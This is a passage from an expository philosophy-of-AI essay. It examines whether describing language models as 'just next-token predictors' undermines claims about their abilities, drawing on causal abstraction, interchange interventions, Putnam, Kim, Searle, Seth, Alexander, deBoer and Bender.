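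Shanahan did not use the nothing-but argument, however. He wrote of "the remarkable capabilities" that these systems "genuinely possess", and his conclusions concern which words to use about them and how far to rely on them. Some readers still took him for a reductionist. He replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he does not endorse the view that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He also regretted writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

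In the same note he explained that "belief" becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, tools such as web search, and a body. A simple chatbot cannot walk across a room to see whether a pot is full of water, and he considers this kind of checking the word's original context. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so by his reasoning "belief" suits them better than it suits the simple question-answering system he discussed in 2022.

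### Are mental explanations superfluous?

A deflationist, someone who thinks it is a mistake to say that language models think, believe or understand, can drop premise 2. They can argue instead that a model's training and arithmetic already explain everything it writes, so we have no reason to suppose that it also reasons. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this a superfluity argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. They treat it separately from arguments that models fail when testers alter a problem, or that a model's history rules out understanding, which a later section covers. A deflationist who makes the superfluity argument is not claiming that a model *cannot* reason, so pointing out that nobody has supported premise 2 does not answer it.

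They say such an argument works only if the reductive explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second. The reductive explanation also has to be the better one.

Suppose a chatbot is given a puzzle with invented words: "Every drell is a tolly. No tolly can swim. Pim is a drell. Can Pim swim?" It answers "No". The reductive explanation is that it predicted the next token after training on a lot of text, including many logic puzzles. The mental explanation is that it combined the three statements and drew the conclusion.

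These explanations do not obviously compete. The best continuation of the puzzle is the answer that follows from its premises, so predicting it well is a logic problem. Grzankowski and colleagues use the example "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" to argue that next-token prediction on broad text includes many reasoning tasks. Shanahan used nearly the same sentence to stress that the user is really asking for likely words. Both can be right about the task, but neither point shows how the model arrived at "mortal". It may have memorised the word from logic textbooks, so invented words make a better test. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn logic from its examples, but nothing in the training objective suggests that it cannot.

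A real alternative to the mental explanation is superficial pattern matching, in which the chatbot recognised the layout of a familiar puzzle and gave the usual ending. A tester can distinguish the two by reordering the sentences, adding an irrelevant remark or including a premise that contradicts common knowledge, such as "No fish can swim". A chatbot that draws valid conclusions from the premises should mostly cope with these changes, while one that only matches layouts should often fail.

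The reductive explanation does badly on the second test because next-token prediction would have explained the chatbot's answer equally well if it had been "Yes" or "Thursday". Deflationists can reply that their account is simpler because it posits no mental capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equal, but here the simpler one predicts far less.

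They go too far, though, when they suggest that reductive explanations predict nothing. Their own paper mentions that LLMs have struggled to count the "r"s in "strawberry", and explains that a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. This low-level fact predicts a particular weakness, much as "eight bits" predicts the calculator's overflow.

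Two further disputes underlie the competition test. A deflationist who says that explanations always compete must either explain why brain chemistry does not make human reasoning superfluous too or accept that it does. Some philosophers also hold that physical causes leave no effects for higher-level causes to produce, a worry the next section discusses.

Grzankowski and colleagues allow that the explanations may compete in one case. If a chatbot writes that it feels lonely, its training on text full of such reports plausibly explains the sentence completely, without supposing that it is lonely. This case differs from the puzzle because a system can write that it is lonely without feeling lonely, but a system that keeps solving new logic puzzles of every kind has the ability to solve them, whatever we call the process.

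### What the objection proves

If the objection succeeds, the speaker has failed to show that the system lacks the ability, but the system may still lack it. Our simple calculator cannot take square roots because it contains only a circuit for adding. A critic who argued that it is just voltages and therefore cannot take square roots would reach a true conclusion by a bad argument.

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they take the comparison with a piano as proof that a language model can reason. The comparison shows only that a dismissive description can be true of something with impressive abilities. To find out whether a model can reason, researchers have to test it on reasoning tasks or find the steps of the reasoning inside it.

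A test can also refute premise 2 outright. If one next-token predictor correctly translates an unfamiliar contract, that refutes "no next-token predictor can translate". When nobody has yet seen an ability in such a system, there is no counterexample, and the objector can say only that the critic has not made the case. How likely the ability is then depends on other evidence, such as how quickly models have improved at easier versions of the same task.

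## When a higher-level description is true of a machine

The level-of-description objection allows higher-level descriptions but does not tell us which of them are true. "This network adds numbers" may be accurate, may overstate what the network does, or may be so empty that it would apply equally well to a stone. Philosophers have worried about empty descriptions for decades, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks have recently run into the same problem in mathematical form.

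### Can a rock run a program?

On a simple view, an object runs a program if we can match its states to the program's so that the two sequences line up. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost anything meets this condition. Suppose a program steps through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B and so has run the program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the program's structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace an even earlier version of the argument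 to Ian Hinckfuss.

If such matches count, "this chatbot follows the rules of logic" may be true, but it is also true of the wall, so nobody learns anything from it. A sceptic could then treat every higher-level description as a story people tell about the arithmetic.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the match must also hold for states the object never passed through. The pocket calculator showed 42 when its owner keyed in 17 + 25, and it would have shown 43 for 17 + 26. Putnam's definitions of A and B cover only the four minutes that happened, so they don't specify what the rock would have done if the program had started in state B.

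Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak for programs that take no input. An object containing a clock and a dial can meet it, because the clock supplies a new state at each moment and the dial settings can stand for different starting points. He therefore also required the program's state to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. In the calculator, each of the eight bits has its own wire, and changing one wire affects the others according to the rules of binary addition. A rock is very unlikely to have parts that interact in this way.

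### Testing a description by intervention

Causal abstraction is a theory that turns this requirement into an experiment, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a full mathematical account of it. Its central condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the low-level system, such as a network, H is the high-level algorithm that supposedly describes it, and i is a change a researcher makes to the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's terms, and ω does the same for the change. The condition holds if changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

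To carry out the test, researchers:

1. write down the algorithm as a set of variables and the rules that connect them;
2. propose a mapping, which states where in the network each variable sits;
3. run the network on one input, but replace the activity at one of those places with the activity that a different input produces there, and make the matching change to the algorithm;
4. check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

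The swap in step 3 is an interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. They run it on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6. They then run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activity from the place that supposedly holds x + y, and put it into a second run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, this changes the intermediate sum from 3 to 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

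These numbers illustrate the procedure well but would make a poor test, because a network that first adds x and z, or y and z, would also give 12. Taking the swapped activity from (7, 0, 4) instead would distinguish the three possibilities.

| Intermediate sum the network holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (7, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
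| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to agree for every pair of inputs, which here means a million pairs. With larger systems, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Millière and Buckner point out that research on large language models aims only for an approximate match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the accuracy score to investigate which pairs of numbers GPT-2 has already added at each of its layers.

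The swap also shows whether the network uses a value, which reading its activity alone would not. Suppose one neuron always equals x + y but has no connection to the output. A researcher who only recorded activity would find the sum there and might conclude that the network uses it, but the output would still be 6 after the swap.

A network may also spread the intermediate sum across several neurons. Write s for x + y, and imagine a network with two neurons between input and output:

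- the first neuron equals 0.6s − 0.8z;
- the second neuron equals 0.8s + 0.6z;
- the output is 1.4 times the second neuron minus 0.2 times the first, which works out as s + z.

The two neurons have activations of −0.6 and 4.2 on (1, 2, 3), and 1.0 and 8.0 on (7, 0, 4). If a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but gives the first neuron its activation from (7, 0, 4), the output is 5.68. Doing the same with only the second neuron gives 11.32. The algorithm gives 10 when s changes from 3 to 7, so neither neuron holds s by itself. But 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second always equals s, and a similar formula gives z. The researcher can therefore convert the two activations into s and z, change s from 3 to 7, leave z at 3, and convert back to activations of 1.8 and 7.4. The output is then exactly 10.

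This conversion is a rotation, like turning a street map until its edges line up with the streets. Trained networks often need one. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that learned to answer "yes" when two pairs of objects both match or both don't. Researchers could not find the obvious algorithm (check whether each pair matches, then compare the results) in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the network's activity.

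### A test that any algorithm can pass

Once we allow rotations, we have to decide which other conversions to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow all of them, however complicated, as long as they are reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the test on any network that meets five conditions:

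- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly;
- changing the activity in any layer can produce any of the possible outputs;
- the network is big enough, and its layers suitably ordered, for the algorithm's variables to fit;
- the network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues write that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, but their theorem requires that the two already give the same outputs. It therefore does not imply that a chess program can calculate tax. The theorem concerns how a system produces its answers. If two algorithms always give the same answers, the unrestricted test cannot show which of them the network uses.

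The condition about information matters too, and the two-neuron adder does not meet it. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activity in the adder, although x + z is 4 for the first and 5 for the second, so no conversion could recover x + z from that activity. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks lose far less information. They prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep the input identifiable in every layer, if the arithmetic is exact.

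Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers trained a second neural network to serve as the mapping, until swaps in the language model had the effects the algorithm predicts. With this mapping, language models whose weights were still random reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy.

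A model with random weights has learned nothing about who gave what to whom, so the skill must have come from training the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. It had passed earlier tests on new sentences with familiar names, so a test exposes the problem only if it differs from the training in the right way.

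### What to allow as a mapping

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which multiply the activities of neurons by fixed numbers and add the results, as in the two-neuron example. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings did better as the language model itself learned the task, and came close to full accuracy only once training had finished. This appears to support the restriction, but linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add some of the skill they seem to find. The researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings, and advise deciding case by case.

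Even a linear mapping can make a network appear to use an intermediate step that has no effect on its output. Suppose one neuron equals x + y, a second equals x + y + z, and the output copies the second. The first neuron has no effect on anything. Yet we can treat the difference between the neurons as z, change x + y from 3 to 7 while keeping that difference at 3, and convert back to neuron values. The second neuron becomes 10, and so does the output, exactly as if the network had added z to an intermediate sum. A pure rotation could not produce this result, because the mapping has to skew the activity. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same flaw and accept that many people would deny that it really runs the algorithm.

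The restriction may also be too strict. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store them non-linearly, using a vector's direction to represent the symbol and its size to represent the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but better methods could find one.

Some philosophers would restrict mappings to natural groupings of parts, which would exclude "r1 or r3" but would require an account of what makes a grouping natural. Others would first determine what the parts of a system represent, then count only mappings consistent with those representations.

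Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the permissive definition, under which even a network with a contorted mapping implements the algorithm, because that mapping still tells a researcher how to control the network's output. But they deny that every true claim about implementation explains much. Sutter and colleagues call the unrestricted notion vacuous. The disagreement is partly about the word "implements", since both groups think a good account of a network should also hold for cases nobody used in building the account.

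Geiger, Harding and Icard use the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided that the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, we should conclude that the earlier success came from something narrower. Likewise, if a network judges whether a price lies between two numbers by comparing numbers, changing the currency should make no difference.

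### Does the low level do all the work?

A critic can accept all of this and still say that the higher-level description is idle, because the arithmetic already fixes every output. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version of this worry, the causal exclusion argument, in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Kim was writing about minds and brains:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
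2. Mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical with them.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in unusual cases, such as when two marksmen hit a victim at the same moment.
4. Therefore mental properties do not cause physical events.

For the two-neuron adder, the argument would be that activities of 1.8 and 7.4 are enough to produce the output 10, so the fact that they encode an intermediate sum of 7 makes no causal contribution. Kim was arguing against philosophers who accept premise 2 while saying that thoughts move our bodies. He did not want to conclude that thoughts have no effects, but he thought these philosophers could keep mental causes only by identifying them with physical ones.

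The interventionist reply starts from a different account of causes, set out in James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), on which X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. On this account, the most detailed description of a cause is not always the best one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, a larger adding network might respond to (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 3) with quite different activity and still give 6 both times. Swapping one pattern of activity for the other would not change the answer, but changing the intermediate sum would. The intermediate sum is therefore a better description of what made the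 difference.

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that a proper intervention holds other causes fixed, and nobody can change the intermediate sum while holding every neuron fixed. Woodward answered in 2015 that this demand makes no sense when one variable depends on the other by definition, as a football team's total depends on each player's goals. Kim's defenders can still say that a cause must produce its effect, not just make a difference to it. This dispute over what causes are remains open.

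Kim's argument has little bearing on what AI systems can do. If he is right, we should attribute the output 10 to the neurons rather than the sum they encode, but the network still outputs 10. Premise 2 is also doubtful for networks. In the two-neuron adder, the intermediate sum is 0.6 times one activity plus 0.8 times the other, so it does not compete with them as a cause.

### A usable test

We have good reason to accept a higher-level description of a machine if it correctly predicts the machine's behaviour in new cases, and if changing the parts that supposedly carry out the description changes the output as predicted. The mapping between the description and the parts has to stay fixed during these tests. For the adding network, a researcher could work out the mapping using only the digits 0 to 4, then test it on swaps with the digits 5 to 9. A mapping that only fits the digits used to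 build it should fail this test, as Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed on new names.

One failure does not always refute a description. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers. But when people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. We don't conclude that they cannot understand questions, because a better explanation is that people often skim over a familiar name. Such an explanation has to predict where further mistakes will occur. Otherwise a defender of the description can add an exception after every failure, until it fits all the past cases but predicts no new ones.

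By this test, "it reasons" is no better a description than "it multiplies matrices" if the speaker is relying on only one impressive conversation and cannot predict which puzzles the system will get wrong.

Some claims need only part of the test. To show that a system can translate contracts, it is enough to predict its success on unfamiliar contracts, and anyone with access to the system can check the prediction. To show that it works by a particular algorithm, someone also has to change its internal activity. For most of the strongest commercial models, only the companies that hold the weights and the researchers they give access to can do that.

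## The comparison with the human brain

People who hear that a chatbot is "just" arithmetic often reply that a brain is just neurons firing, and yet people think. This is the parity argument: a reductive description that fits human brains equally well cannot count against machines alone. It has four steps:

1. A human brain is nothing but cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals.
2. People reason, translate and write computer programs, and they do so with their brains.
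3. Therefore a system can be nothing but simple low-level operations and still do these things.
4. Therefore we cannot conclude that a chatbot lacks these abilities merely because it is nothing but simple low-level operations.

According to the level-of-description objection, the critic has not supported a general premise. The parity argument offers a counterexample to that premise, but only if the premise is broad, such as "no collection of simple mechanical steps can reason". Brains do not multiply matrices on chips, so a critic can retreat to the narrower claim that matrix multiplication cannot produce reasoning. The critic then has to explain what pulses in cells can do that multiplications cannot. Someone who believes that people think with an immaterial soul can also consistently reject step 2.

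The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using this argument in 2002 against John Searle, whose own argument appears below. Kurzweil pointed out that brains work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves, so Searle's reasoning would show that people can't understand anything either. The psychologist Steven Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that such creatures think.

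The best-known recent version of this comparison is a joke that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted on December 4, 2022, four days after the company released ChatGPT: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The linguist Emily Bender had coined "stochastic parrot" to describe language models as stringing words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Language Hat's *Linguist vs. Chatbots* quotes the tweet from Elizabeth Weil's New York Magazine profile of Bender.

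Altman's tweet suggests that people and language models are alike. The four steps support only a weaker conclusion, that the reductive description does not separate things that can think from things that cannot. Brains and livers are both "just cells", so "just cells" is a useless test for thinking, but this does not show that livers think or work like brains. Showing that people and language models are alike would take further evidence that they resemble each other in the respects that matter.

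### Alexander's levels of optimisation

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) in response to readers of Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument who insisted that chatbots still basically run on next-token prediction. He thinks these readers confuse levels of optimisation, meaning the nested processes that shaped a system. He argues that people are also next-token predictors on every level where an AI is one.

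In people, the outermost process is evolution, which favoured genes that helped their carriers survive and reproduce. Genes cannot record facts about an individual's life, such as their native language or their mother's face. In theory they could record skills such as walking, but the genome is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution therefore produced brains that learn from experience. Alexander says their most powerful learning method is predictive coding, in which the brain keeps guessing its next sensation and adjusts its connections when it guesses wrong. Someone who meets a tiger can best predict what they will see, hear and feel by knowing that tigers pounce and bite. Prediction therefore builds a "world-model", a store of knowledge about how things behave.

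AI companies play the role of evolution in this comparison. Like evolution, they relied on learning, mainly by next-token prediction, because writing down everything a model should know would have been inefficient.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, favouring survival and reproduction | Companies, seeking profit |
| Main learning method | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
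| Result of learning | A world-model and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a world-model and methods of its own |
| Low-level workings | Odd geometric patterns in neurons that track location | Odd geometric patterns in artificial neurons |

His argument against "just a next-token predictor" compares different rows of this table. Everything about people goes back to what helped their ancestors reproduce, but someone doing a sum does not think about sex, or about how a correct answer might lead to a job and a family. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. So the goal of the process that shaped a mind need not appear in its thoughts, and a model that learned by predicting tokens need not solve a problem by working out which token usually comes next. As an example, Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude determines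 where to break a line of text.

He admits that the evolutionary analogy is slightly off, because it compares evolution with next-token prediction, which is at a different level. He still thinks it explains the point better than the exact comparison, since most sceptics have never heard that people are predictors too.

The evolutionary argument is the more secure part of the essay because it doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. Evolution selects for one thing but produced people, who do many others, and this one case is enough to refute the claim that a model shaped by prediction only predicts. But a process can also select for one thing and produce little else, so we can't use the analogy to determine which abilities a given model has learned.

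Alexander sometimes goes further and claims that AIs resemble people. He writes that the inside of an AI's thoughts probably looks like a world-model, "the same as yours", and that the strange low-level methods of people and machines are about equally creepy because the same kind of process designed both. But two systems can be equally strange in different ways. Alexander accepts that some differences in their algorithms may be important. One reader defending him in the comments on Astral Codex Ten argued only that such systems may never become intelligent or conscious, but that "it's just a next token predictor" has no bearing on whether they do.

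### Do brains predict the next sensation?

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, describes predictive processing, a family of theories that includes predictive coding. These theories hold that the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses the signals to correct the guess. At each stage, the brain passes upward the prediction error, which is the difference between what it expected and what it got. This reverses a common picture of perception, in which the eyes send a signal inward and the brain assembles an image from it. Seth therefore describes perception as a "controlled hallucination".

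The theories are influential, but the evidence for them is uneven. Brains respond to surprise. When a different tone interrupts a series of identical ones, electrodes on the scalp record a stronger response to it within about a quarter of a second, even if the listener is reading and ignoring the tones. But this may happen simply because neurons respond less to a tone that has been repeated many times. Researchers still dispute the more specific claim that some neurons in the cortex carry predictions while others carry errors. Alexander is right that many neuroscientists take predictive coding seriously, but his argument treats it as a settled account of how brains learn.

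Even if the theory is correct, the brain's predictions differ from token prediction in several ways. For example, a language model predicts the next item in a sequence, whereas in many predictive coding models, higher areas of the brain predict what lower areas are currently signalling. Describing the brain as predicting "the next sensation" is therefore incomplete.

A larger difference is in how predictions lead to action. A chatbot outputs its prediction, whereas a person who predicts that a tiger will pounce jumps aside to avoid being hurt. Some supporters of the theory reply that movement is also a kind of prediction, in which the brain predicts that the arm is raised and the muscles make this true. This idea is more speculative than the theory's account of perception. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who agreed with the essay made a simpler point, that people also generate remarks and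 judge them before speaking.

Brains also use prediction to regulate the body. Seth thinks their main function is to keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within bounds, and that predicting these quantities helps the brain control them. On his account, moods and emotions are perceptions of how well this regulation is going. A language model has no body to regulate, and nothing in next-token prediction corresponds to staying alive.

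People and language models also learn from different amounts and kinds of data. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words every day for 20 years takes in about 219 million words. A model trained on a trillion words has read more than 4,000 times as many. But words are only a small part of what people take in, since they also see, touch and move things, and can try something to find out what happens. These differences are a reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but they don't mean that either learner must fail at a particular task.

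### "Does that sound remotely plausible to you?"

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Almond Butter Test*, finds the comparison between brains and language models absurd. Nobody ever told him what almond butter was. He knew that people make peanut butter from peanuts, and correctly assumed that almond butter was the same sort of thing made from almonds. He credits this to a "theory of the world", a connected understanding of food, plants and much else. If brains worked like language models, he argues, he would have had to consult an unfathomably large set of texts and work out a statistically likely string of words. He adds that evolution could not have produced anything so wasteful, because animals have to conserve energy and have no server farms.

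He is right that people learn language from much less text than language models do. But he compares his own thoughts with a machine's low-level workings, which is the mismatch Alexander complains of. "Almond butter is probably like peanut butter" is what deBoer noticed himself thinking, and he could not notice what his neurons did to produce the thought. His picture of the machine is also inaccurate. A language model does not look anything up in its training text when it answers, unless developers have connected it to a search tool. It uses the weights that training left behind, which may or may not support an inference like his. (DeBoer also believes that almonds are legumes, which they are not. His inference survived the mistake.)

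DeBoer distinguishes two replies from readers. Some said that our brains do work like language models, and his objections count against that claim. Others asked how he knew that brains don't work this way, and he answers that ignorance about the brain should make people more sceptical of claims for AI. That is a good reply to anyone who treats our ignorance as evidence that brains and language models are alike, but it doesn't count against the weak conclusion, which doesn't require them to be alike.

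DeBoer concedes nearly everything about capability. He expects image generators to stop making the mistakes he shows, and says that a plane's speed does not refute critics who compare it with an eagle. He also describes a program that Douglas Hofstadter's group at Indiana University wrote to solve jumbled-word puzzles by trial and error, as people do. It was much slower than a program that tries every arrangement of the letters and checks a dictionary, and it sometimes missed words. So deBoer's case bears on whether machines understand as people do. He thinks that accurate output can never prove that they do, although it can still count as evidence when the questions are new. He says mainly that consciousness belongs to living bodies and that nobody knows how it arises.

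Bender objects to the comparison itself. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, Bender (2024) reports that people often ask her how they can know that she isn't just a stochastic parrot. She has decided not to talk with anyone who won't accept her humanity as an axiom of the conversation. She blames the metaphor of the brain as a computer, which in her view makes computers look wiser and people simpler than they are. She also criticises a writer who likened language models to Deafblind people to argue that the models may have concepts, because this uses disabled people's lives to vouch for a machine. She told Weil, in a comment on Altman's tweet quoted by Language Hat, that people are so eager to believe in these models that they devalue themselves to match.

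Bender's complaint is fair against Altman's version, which reduces people to what the label describes. The four-step argument does the opposite, since step 2 is the premise that people really do reason. Bender is a counterexample only if she is more than a parrot. The argument doesn't require anyone to doubt her humanity, and asking her to prove it is both unnecessary and rude.

Her moral point is strongest on questions of consciousness and rights, since people are entitled to human rights whatever a machine turns out to be. It gives no reason to think that a machine cannot do a task. Her separate case that language models do not understand rests on the difference between the form of words and their meaning, not on dehumanisation. She also usefully warns that a program may pass a test without the ability a person would use to pass it, which is a reason for better tests.

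### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives a much more careful reason for treating brains and computers differently. Searle rejects "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, but has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People infer that the man did not eat it, and the program gave the same answer. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows English instructions for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information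 about restaurants, a story and some questions, and the instructions are the program. With practice, he gives answers that nobody can distinguish from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand either.

He answered several replies in advance:

- **The whole system understands, though the man does not.** Searle imagines memorising the rules and symbols and doing all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still knows no Chinese.
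- **A robot with cameras and limbs would understand.** The camera would only send him more symbols, and he would not know that his replies moved an arm.
- **A program that copied a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand.** Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man turn the taps. He thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

Searle does not dismiss computers as nothing but machines. Asked whether a machine could think, he answers that people "are precisely such machines". He also accepts that a brain runs programs, in the sense that we can describe it as doing so, but he denies that anything understands *solely* because it runs the right program. He holds that brains understand because of their particular biology, much as plants photosynthesise because of their chemistry, and he leaves open whether something made of other materials could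 have the same powers.

Critics dispute the step from the man to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but say the argument commits the fallacy of composition, since no neuron understands English either. They also imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to see. Pinker thinks that a man shuffling symbols by hand misleads us in a similar way. David Chalmers attacks the principle that symbols and rules alone cannot produce meaning. He says that a recipe is also only symbols, which are not enough for crumbliness, but following it produces a crumbly cake. A running program, unlike one printed on paper, is a physical process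 with effects. Searle would answer that the physical process adds nothing relevant to understanding, because the man in the room carries it out and still understands no Chinese.

Searle's argument does not count against capability, because he assumes the room performs perfectly. A company could use the room to answer its Chinese letters. Whether the argument counts against understanding depends on whether we trust the man's own report to tell us about the whole system. Searle later tied understanding to conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, if two speakers behave identically and only one has the experience, nobody can detect "real" understanding from outside. Searle could reply that in his own case he can tell the difference between reading English and copying Chinese.

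### Simulated storms and living brains

Searle also argued that simulating a thing does not produce it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so we should not expect a simulation of a mind to think. Seth uses the same example and adds that simulated digestion digests nothing. But he makes an exception for things that are themselves computations, so the argument applies to minds only if the mind is not a computation.

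Arithmetic is a computation, so a program that simulates a clerk adding 17 and 25 has added them. A program that simulates a mathematician writing a proof produces a proof that other mathematicians can check. The same is true of translations, chess moves and computer code, including code that breaks into someone else's network. A simulated storm also produces a real forecast. Simulation does fall short for abilities that require a body, since simulating someone washing up cleans no plates, but a program that controls a real robot arm is handling real plates.

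A strict follower of Searle might deny that a computer really calculates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, on the weak AI view a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation, just as its understanding is. But the answer is still 42, whatever we call the process. The storm argument is therefore weakest when used to deny that AI has a capability. When used to deny understanding or consciousness, it works only if these are not computations, which is what the two sides disagree about.

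Seth gives several reasons for thinking that consciousness is not a computation. In a computer, a program can be separated from its hardware and run on another machine, but he sees no such division in a brain. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a silicon part that copied them perfectly would need a metabolism too. Living tissue also changes continuously in physical time, whereas an algorithm stays the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years. He also thinks feelings begin in the body's regulation of itself. He therefore defends a version of what Searle called biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things.

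The example shows that neurons do more than pass signals, but not that the rest of what they do matters to experience. An opponent could say that a replacement for a neuron need only copy what affects the rest of the brain. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth's view with an earlier essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life is "inherently computational". If they are right, Seth's contrast between living things and computation fails.

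Seth's doubts do not extend to what machines can do. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and thinks it is reasonable to say that AI systems have some. He also observes that AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is rather similar inside to a language model, yet as far as he knows nobody has claimed that it is conscious. People make that claim about chatbots because chatbots talk. This observation counts against judging any system by its mechanism alone.

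Seth and Alexander both rely on predictive processing but draw opposite lessons from it. Alexander takes it to show that people and language models come from similar learning processes. Seth thinks the resemblance is slight, because prediction in a brain is inseparable from keeping a body alive. Both can still accept the weak conclusion. If Seth is right that chatbots have no experiences, it is because they lack a living body, and we could not have established that they have no experiences from a description such as "just matrix multiplication".

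## What a model is trained to do and what it learns to do

"Predicting the next word" is most accurate as a description of pretraining, where the task has an exact mathematical form. At each position in the training text, the software takes the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, takes its logarithm, changes the sign, and averages the results over the whole text:

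L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L, the loss.

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the network gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.51, 1.39 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 1.63. If an adjustment raises the last probability to 0.10, the loss falls to 1.40. The loss would be 0 if the network gave every actual token a probability of 1, and about 10.8 if it treated all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely.

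The logarithm in the loss penalizes overconfidence. If a phrase continues with "stove" six times in ten, a network that assigns "stove" a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A network that assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98.

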